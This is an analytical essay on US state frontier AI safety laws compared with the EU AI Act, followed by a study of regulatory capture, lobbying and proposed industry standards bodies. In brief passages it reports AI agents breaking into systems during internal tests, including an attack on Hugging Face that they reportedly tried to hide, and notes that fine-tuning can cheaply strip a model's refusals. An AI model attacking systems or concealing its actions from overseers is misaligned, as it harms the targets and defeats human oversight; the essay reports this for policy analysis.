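Three American states have passed nearly identical laws for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

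California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds.

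New York originally planned to combine the compute threshold with a training-cost threshold of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The state dropped the cost threshold to match California.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum revenue for the developers it covers. It puts basic duties on all developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and also requires the developer to assess and reduce severe risks. Small firms get simpler ways to comply, but they are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

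| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue needed for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
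| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Registration | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year | Developer notifies the Commission |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

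Large frontier developers in the three states have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must provide a much shorter report with each release, covering details such as the model's languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the fines in the state laws apply only to large developers.

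The fines are small even for them. A company earning $20 billion a year makes $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls, and the company publishes the report with redactions. According to MultiState, New York's legislators had also proposed outside audits, but the final law doesn't include them.

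An Illinois audit mainly tests whether a company follows the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it carefully. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks.

### Four invented developers

The effect of the thresholds is easier to see with examples.

- The large lab earns $20 billion a year and trains its models with far more than 10²⁶ operations.
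- The new lab has 100 staff, no revenue and $2 billion from investors. It has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- The adapter is a start-up with 30 staff. It downloads an open model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10²⁴.
- The companion app has 20 million users and $50 million in revenue. It rents a model from the large lab and trains nothing itself.

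| | Three state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab | All duties, plus yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | All systemic-risk duties |
| New lab | Short release reports, incident reports and a ban on misleading statements, with no fines | All systemic-risk duties, with some allowance for size |
| Adapter | No duties | No duties as a model developer |
| Companion app | No duties | Rules for its product, such as telling users that they are talking to AI |

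The most worrying gap in the state laws concerns the new lab, because its model could be as dangerous as the large lab's. Reaching the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes around 69 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time and costs about $140 million at $2 an hour, assuming each chip runs at 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. OpenAI could have done that much computing in about 40 hours with all the computing power it was using in December 2025. A lab with $2 billion can also afford it, and may train such a model years before it earns $500 million.

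The new lab has even fewer duties if it doesn't release its model. A developer must file the short report only when it makes a model available to others, and only large developers have to tell the state about the risks of internal use. A lab that sells nothing and uses its model privately to speed up its own research could operate at the frontier without ever filing a routine report. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and its safety staff would have whistleblower protection in California and Illinois. But the lack of routine reports is a serious omission, because the 2026 break-ins all happened during internal tests.

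New York and Illinois require only large frontier developers to register, so a smaller developer above the compute threshold would not appear on an official list. Officials already know who most of the large developers are. Registering every developer above the threshold would burden the companies very little and help regulators find the ones they might otherwise miss.

The revenue test also lags. A lab that earned nothing in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028, and Illinois allows another 90 days before the audit duty begins. But a new lab that a technology group controls counts as large from the start, because the law adds the group's revenue to the lab's.

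The adapter is not covered because the original model and the fine-tuning add up to only 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it had started with a model above 10²⁶, it would probably still not be covered in California and New York, whose definitions depend on how much computing power the developer itself has used. The wording in Illinois is less clear. In the EU, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of its developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the adapter used 2%.

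Leaving out the adapter is sensible if it teaches the model to summarise contracts, but less sensible if it removes the model's refusals, which takes very little compute. Compute is a much better measure of the effort of training a model than of how much more dangerous a change makes it.

The state laws don't cover the companion app for two reasons. It trains no frontier model, and the harm it is most likely to do doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. That definition covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that contributes to several users' suicides over two years doesn't meet the definition, even if a frontier developer runs it.

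Other laws deal with such apps by regulating how people use AI. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. MultiState notes that New York has passed its own chatbot rules, and ZwillGen (2025) describes similar efforts in other states. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, an Illinois bill sponsored by Didech, combined the two approaches. As introduced, it would have required both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish safety and child protection plans.

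### Regulating companies, models or uses

Each of these developers is easier to cover with a different kind of rule. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should mainly target large companies rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year or plans to do so this year. They list possible duties ranging from disclosure to supervision like that of a nuclear plant, but don't say how strict the duties should be.

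They object to model-based rules partly because they consider training compute a poor guide to capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier.

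Compute is also hard to count. Developers use one model to generate training data for another, restart failed training runs and may soon have models that keep learning while customers use them. A law has to specify which of these operations count, and a company near the threshold will prefer a definition that keeps it below. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes accounting rules to reduce gaming of the threshold. The rules are also meant to avoid discouraging safety work, which could happen if the compute used to make a model safer pushed a developer over the threshold.

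A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

Some risks come from how a company is run rather than from a single model. A company might let a spy steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where poor management can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs are different because they don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

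Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules would be weaker and more burdensome than entity-based ones. A business that rents a model can't tell whether the model learned to deceive people during training, and broad rules on use can affect almost everyone. They argue that under a bill considered in Texas in 2025, a small firm might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would influence who saw the advert. That is a good argument against broad use-based rules, but a narrow rule for companion chatbots avoids most of the problem and covers a company that an entity-based law would miss.

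A company could try to evade a spending threshold by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that any attempt would be obvious with only five to ten American firms near the frontier. This is another way concentration makes regulation easier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take a different objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread, companies well behind the frontier could help someone build a weapon, and a law that covers only the biggest spenders would not apply to them. The two admit they have no very good answer. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so the problem is no longer distant. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), though a law like the one he proposed would cover the company.

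The main argument for exempting small firms is that the fixed costs of oversight take a much larger share of their revenue. Those costs could discourage new companies and leave the market even more concentrated. Overseeing small firms would also take up the time of regulators who have few examiners. SB 53's preamble states the aim of not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier".

But the same preamble also states that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, lighter rules can help entrants win customers by being less safe, which is another reason for caution. The cost argument is also much weaker for the new lab than for the adapter, since spending $2 million on oversight would take 0.1% of the $2 billion the lab has raised.

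Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding which companies pay for regulators, because it shows what they can afford from their sales, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A spending threshold would cover the new lab if it spent more than $1 billion a year, but would still miss a lab that trained one powerful model for $300 million. A law could avoid both gaps by keeping the compute threshold for cheap duties, such as registration and reports on internal use, and basing expensive ones on either revenue or spending.

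The existing state laws are partly entity-based. They cover a company based on the compute used to train its models, but the frameworks they require also address security, internal governance and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. The thresholds may need to change over time, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definitions each year, with its first assessment due by January 1, 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states and countries still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have often blocked legislation.

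### Compliance so far

There is little official evidence about compliance because the laws are new. California's first summary of safety incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The summaries must be anonymised, and with so few companies, officials may leave out details that would identify one.

The definition of a critical safety incident could also keep the number of reported incidents low. It covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the 2026 break-ins, so most of the definition did not apply to them. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe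 and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face, which the agents reportedly tried to hide, might qualify, but the incidents that resulted from a misconfigured test probably would not. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and treats which companies the law should cover as a question the state still has to settle.

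In the best-known dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because the law holds companies to rules they write themselves, it is harder to show that a company with a vague framework has broken the law. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

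The EU relies more on officials and less on public documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires developers to publish their reports, whereas similar disclosures under the EU act go directly to regulators. A small regulator can review the disclosures of a few large companies, but outsiders will find it harder to tell who is complying. Most leading American developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 to demonstrate compliance with the act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still follow the act, but the Commission has been able to fine them for breaking the act's rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026.

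## How large companies influence those who oversee them

Before a company has to obey a rule, it can try to change what the rule requires or who enforces it. Every industry does this, and much of it is legitimate. Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

Capture is easier to allege than to prove, because a company that gets its way may simply have had the better argument. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that the industry acted to change the policy, and show that the policy then moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest.

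Influence can pass through at least four channels, and each has an innocent version.

| Channel | Ordinary participation | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and campaign money | A company argues for its position, and officials also hear its opponents | Officials weaken a rule after private lobbying and have no good public reason |
| Control of information | A company gives officials confidential data that they can verify | Officials have to rely on the company's account, or let it shape rules that others can't read |
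| Movement of staff | An expert changes jobs and accepts limits on lobbying former colleagues | An official favours a company and then goes to work for it |
| Funding of research | A company publishes its own studies and gives critics access to data | A company blocks unwelcome findings, or researchers avoid subjects that might upset a funder |

Concentration should make lobbying easier because each firm gets a larger share of the benefit, a reason the economist Mancur Olson gave in 1965. Suppose that weakening a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry and requires a $20 million campaign. If the industry has five equal firms, each gains $200 million, so any one of them would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. With 1,000 equal firms, each gains $1 million, so none will pay unless they can agree to share the cost.

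AI doesn't fit this model perfectly. Investors can organise on behalf of small firms. A venture fund that owned 10% of each of 500 of these firms would gain $50 million and could also afford the campaign. The largest AI companies also disagree about which rules they want.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report their spending every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Meta's total includes lobbying on other issues, such as children's safety and antitrust, so it overstates what the company spent on AI policy.

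The election spending is larger, and AI companies and executives fund opposing sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), supports replacing state laws with light national rules. It announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The same month, The New York Times reported that Meta was starting a $65 million campaign to support AI-friendly candidates in state elections.

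Alex Bores, a New York legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future paid for advertisements against him, and a group linked to Public First paid for others supporting him.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry has a single interest. Funding is also uneven, since the three sums above come to $190 million for lighter rules and $20 million for stricter ones. But these are early announcements rather than final totals, and Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so official disclosures give an incomplete picture of its side.

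Companies that spend heavily to influence policy can still lose. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Several large technology companies and investors had wanted the ban, and Anthropic had opposed it.

The RAISE Act is better evidence that lobbying works. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and the final version cut the fines by 90% and dropped the prohibition. These events meet two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test if the prohibition was in the public interest. But Hochul's public reason for the changes was to match California's law, and companies do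 benefit from having one set of rules instead of two.

### The order behind the review framework

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that created a process for the government to review frontier models before release. He had been due to sign a stricter draft on May 21. According to The Next Web, that draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, and Trump scrapped it because he thought it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

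According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Sacks had left the White House in March and later praised the final order because it "expressly forbids" any new licensing regime, California Insider reported.

This sequence looks more like capture than most lobbying does, because an investor with access to the president objected privately and the rule became much weaker. But the account of Sacks's role is second-hand, and a president who wanted fast AI development may not have needed much persuading.

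The order set up a classified process for measuring what a model can do, which determines whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA administers the benchmarks for this process, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order also set up a separate, voluntary framework for dealing with developers, which it did not classify. Under this framework, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), developers would ask the government whether a model was covered and give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to it. Some "trusted partners" could then use the model before the public.

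### Who has seen the framework

The White House finished its AI framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. On August 4 staff went through the framework with industry, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

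Reports differ on how many small companies were involved. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" at the August meeting. According to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Both reports can be true if a few small companies attended and most did not.

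The framework doesn't currently apply to open-weight models, although officials told companies they might add these models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, could benefit from the exemption, and its chief executive met Trump the week before the August meeting. The timing alone is poor evidence that the chief executive influenced the exemption, which also spares many smaller developers a review.

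Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026).

Anthropic funds Public First, a sister organisation of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the letter. Brad Carson co-founded both. This connection doesn't explain the letter very well, because Anthropic had already seen the framework, and the signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation.

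The complaint about smaller companies is strongest for a lab approaching the frontier. Axios reported that the threshold for a covered model is classified and that the government will tell developers what it is only "as appropriate". A new lab might plan a launch and then learn that its model needs a month of government testing first. A large lab that commented on the draft could have built that month into its schedule. Small companies far from the frontier lose much less, since the framework requires nothing of them, though they may also miss out on early access as trusted partners.

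Secrecy affects outside oversight too. Protect Democracy argues that independent evaluators can't find out whether the government tests for failures like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. They might repeat the government's tests or, worse, assume it has tested for something it hasn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts this with banking, where outside auditors know how the rules define a violation.

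### The government's reasons and what followed

According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmarks, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass, and an adversary could learn which abilities worried the government most. That reasoning applies less clearly to the procedure. The second reason is weaker still, since agencies often publish drafts for comment. In August a White House official gave a different defense, telling Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

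Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 for records on the White House's AI pre-release review framework. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They include the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

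The government cited the national security exemption among its grounds for withholding the framework. That exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Either the official spoke imprecisely, or somebody has since classified at least part of the framework. A court may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

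Most of the withheld records are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model early. The government says it drew up the partner list from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. If those lists came from the labs, as seems likely, the biggest labs' existing customers had an advantage in getting early access, even if nobody intended it.

The government has restricted other information too. In June, officials told CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. There is no public evidence that the labs asked for the pause.

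On September 29 the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

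Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, joined the force days after revealing that his agency was investigating several of the companies. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Ferguson now helps manage the government's relationship with companies he is investigating. He could use his role on the force to learn more about them, or find it awkward to bring a case that upsets the accord.

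### Whether the government serves the labs

If this overseer had come to serve the large labs, it would probably have treated them better. It suspended two of Anthropic's models in June. It then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners and approved a broad release only in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre signed the coalition letter, so it is a party to the dispute. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, also describes the programme as a de facto licensing regime.

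In August a federal judge found the government's attempts to punish Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Those attempts included the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Austin recounts that the following month Trump threatened frontier companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development.

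These cases suggest that the government wants control over the labs and is willing to hurt them to get it. They don't rule out capture, because an administration can favour one lab and punish another, or protect the industry from public scrutiny while bullying its members. The Center for American Progress worries that favouritism could lead the government to approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's. Outsiders would have a hard time spotting this because the rules and the list of trusted partners are both secret.

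The framework is therefore good evidence that a few companies had privileged access to the rulemaking, but it only weakly supports the claim that they controlled the result. Showing control would require comparing the draft, the labs' comments and the final text to see whether the changes weakened the reviews.

### Movement between labs, government and policy institutes

People move between AI companies and their overseers in both directions. Jade Leung co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked on governance at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano led research on aligning language models at OpenAI before becoming head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Dean Ball, who proposed regulating frontier companies as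 entities, worked on the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI.

Politicians have also gone to work for AI companies. Rishi Sunak founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, when he was prime minister, and became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. The UK's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government until two years after he left office.

An official who hopes for a job at a lab might go easy on it. A former employee may also share the lab's view of which risks matter, or still own stock in it. The usual defense of hiring from labs is that governments, like outside evaluators, have few other places to find the expertise. An agency that refused to hire former lab staff would have to rely more on what the companies told it. Concentration makes these conflicts of interest worse, because in an industry with fifty frontier labs an agency could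 hire from one to inspect another.

Studies of other agencies differ on whether officials who later move to the private sector are more lenient while in government. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined firms defending its targets had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because a lawyer can impress a future employer by winning.

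The evidence on AI consists mostly of career histories, which show only that officials had an opportunity to favour companies. None of the people named above is known to have done a favour for a future employer. A better test would compare how officials treated the labs they later joined with how they treated other labs, but very few officials have made the move and most of their decisions are confidential. Until such a comparison is possible, waiting periods and a requirement to sell shares would reduce the temptation to favour companies without excluding experts.

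Some critics of the industry also move between government and outside groups. Sarah Myers West, who used to advise the FTC on AI, helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated power in technology.

### Who produces safety research

Overseers also depend on research to learn what to look for. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It classifies 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, with the help of an OpenAI model.

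Universities wrote about two-thirds of these safety papers, 795 to the companies' 383. Safety made up 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

The companies' research gets more attention than the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. For generative AI research in general, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22, after Strauss and colleagues divided credit for joint papers. Citations measure influence rather than quality, and a paper from the developer of a famous model will attract readers whatever its merits. That influence matters because officials and students are likely to judge which problems are important from the most widely cited papers.

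Most of the companies' safety research is about aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with a group of high-stakes issues that arise once people use a product, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Work on ethics and bias now comes only from universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial reason to avoid subjects that might lead to lawsuits or put off customers. For example, Character.AI's users would have benefited from more research on addictive chatbots.

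Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, however, because the universities' figure for the same issues was only 6%. Academics may lack the data, since companies hold the records of what people ask their models and what goes wrong, and outsiders rarely see them. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers structured access to such records, with some protection from liability for what the researchers find.

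The study covers only eleven institutions and ends in March 2025. It also counts authors by employer, so it can't show whether company grants, free computing or the hope of a job affect what university researchers choose to study.

There is some evidence that companies suppress findings, though it is thinner. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Former employees said the company had become reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look bad. A company is entitled to protect trade secrets, but if it also withholds safety findings, an overseer who relies on published research will underestimate the risk.

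### The case for putting concentration first

Myers West of AI Now makes a broader argument in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*. She points out that a few firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour needed to build AI at scale, and that for more than a decade they have also influenced what researchers work on, how they advance in their careers and what the field counts as progress. In her view, these firms then fill the gaps between national governments with their own standards forums, which would include the industry authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now planning.

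If she is right, the companies can influence officials without bribes or threats. An official who has read their research, hired their former staff and used their benchmarks may sincerely agree that the best way to make AI safe is for the leading labs to build it first. Carpenter and Moss's test would not detect this kind of influence, because no policy changes direction. This also weakens the argument, because a regulator's agreement with the labs can be explained as capture even when the labs are right.

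The AI Now Institute's leaders said the 2025 AI Action Plan was "written by Big Tech interests". The plan did favour the industry, but it also encouraged open-weight models, which compete with the products of OpenAI and Anthropic, so "Big Tech" is too broad a term to describe who wanted which parts of the plan.

### Start-ups and their investors

Others argue that small companies and their investors fight oversight at least as hard as large companies do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill, signed by more than 100 start-up founders, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. The bill would have covered hardly any start-ups, but many built on open-weight models and feared that developers would stop releasing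 them. OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed the bill, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

Something similar had happened in Europe the year before. Mistral, then months old, lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead. The final act kept binding rules, but a company with a few dozen staff had gained the support of a national government.

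Start-ups disagree among themselves, as large labs do. More than 20 technology founders and executives signed a letter supporting the federal AI safety institute, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Investors also accuse the large labs of wanting regulation to burden their rivals. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. SB 53, which Anthropic had just endorsed, is a poor example of such a strategy because its main duties apply only to large developers. The accusation would be more convincing against a licensing system that imposed the same fixed cost on every developer, or against secret rules that only large labs had helped to write.

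Start-ups and their backers have matched the large companies in money and political connections. Andreessen Horowitz has helped fund one of the largest AI campaign groups, and a venture capitalist reportedly helped stop a stricter executive order. If the frontier labs broke up into fifty smaller ones, this influence would probably continue, because the same investors could pay for it.

Influence through control of information depends much more on concentration than influence through advertising does. Andreessen Horowitz can buy advertisements, but only Anthropic can tell officials what an unreleased Claude model did in testing. Officials, like the company's outside evaluators, therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

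## Standards bodies run by the largest companies

The companies that hold this information could use it to check one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a self-regulatory body for frontier AI, an organisation that companies set up and fund to write and enforce rules for their own industry. Such a body is fairly easy to form because there are so few frontier developers, but its members could use it against smaller rivals.

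### Why a small group can agree on rules

Among three companies, only three pairs might disagree, compared with 7,140 pairs among 120 companies. Each large company also gets more of the benefit from standards, as it does from lobbying, so a company that would bear 30% of the losses from an industry-wide disaster might sensibly fund an entire standards body to make one less likely.

Rules help only if the members keep to them. In a standard model of such agreements, n companies share a benefit equally in every period for as long as all of them obey. A company that cheats takes the whole benefit until the others notice, T periods later, and then the agreement collapses and nobody gains anything. If each company values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain today, obeying pays when

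δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If cheating is discovered after one period, three companies can sustain the agreement with a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.67, but 20 companies need at least 0.95. If discovery takes four periods, the minimums rise to 0.90 for three companies and 0.99 for 20. A small group can therefore sustain the agreement with more impatient members and slower detection.

Frontier developers can watch one another fairly well. Each can test a rival's model on the day it is released, and a huge purchase of chips is hard to hide. They can see much less of how a rival uses an unreleased model, so a rule about releases would be easier to enforce than one about internal use.

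Economists developed this reasoning to explain price-fixing, and the formula applies whether or not the agreement is good for the public. Three companies that can hold each other to a testing rule could also enforce a minimum price.

### How a standard can shut rivals out

In 1980 the American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential private safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal to approve plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law.

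An AI standard could exclude competitors with less effort, because a rule can sound neutral and still burden some companies much more than others. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the July 2026 essay that started the current plan, Hassabis wants labs to help fix critical vulnerabilities after they release a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user, but when an open-weight developer publishes a corrected version, people can keep using the old one. The rule may still be good, since the old copies are dangerous, but closed labs would not bear most of the burden.

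Testing before release would also require a new lab to show its unreleased model to a body that its largest competitors fund, and to trust the staff not to share what they learn with those competitors.

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, which would remove most of the direct cost to small companies. But he expects the label "Frontier Lab" to "carry significant prestige". If banks and hospitals bought only from companies with that label, an exempt start-up could lose sales because it had never had to pass the tests.

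### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

Hassabis proposed that the United States establish a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. It would decide which models counted as frontier by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Labs would voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas like hacking and biology. It would at first develop the tests in consultation with the labs, but later write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before the lab could deploy it in the United States.

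Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board of his proposed AI watchdog to be independent, and that he hoped the watchdog could start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The idea was popular at first. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who opposes most AI regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had similar plans. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they and the idea's proposer all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted independent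 audits and a clear timetable for making the reviews mandatory.

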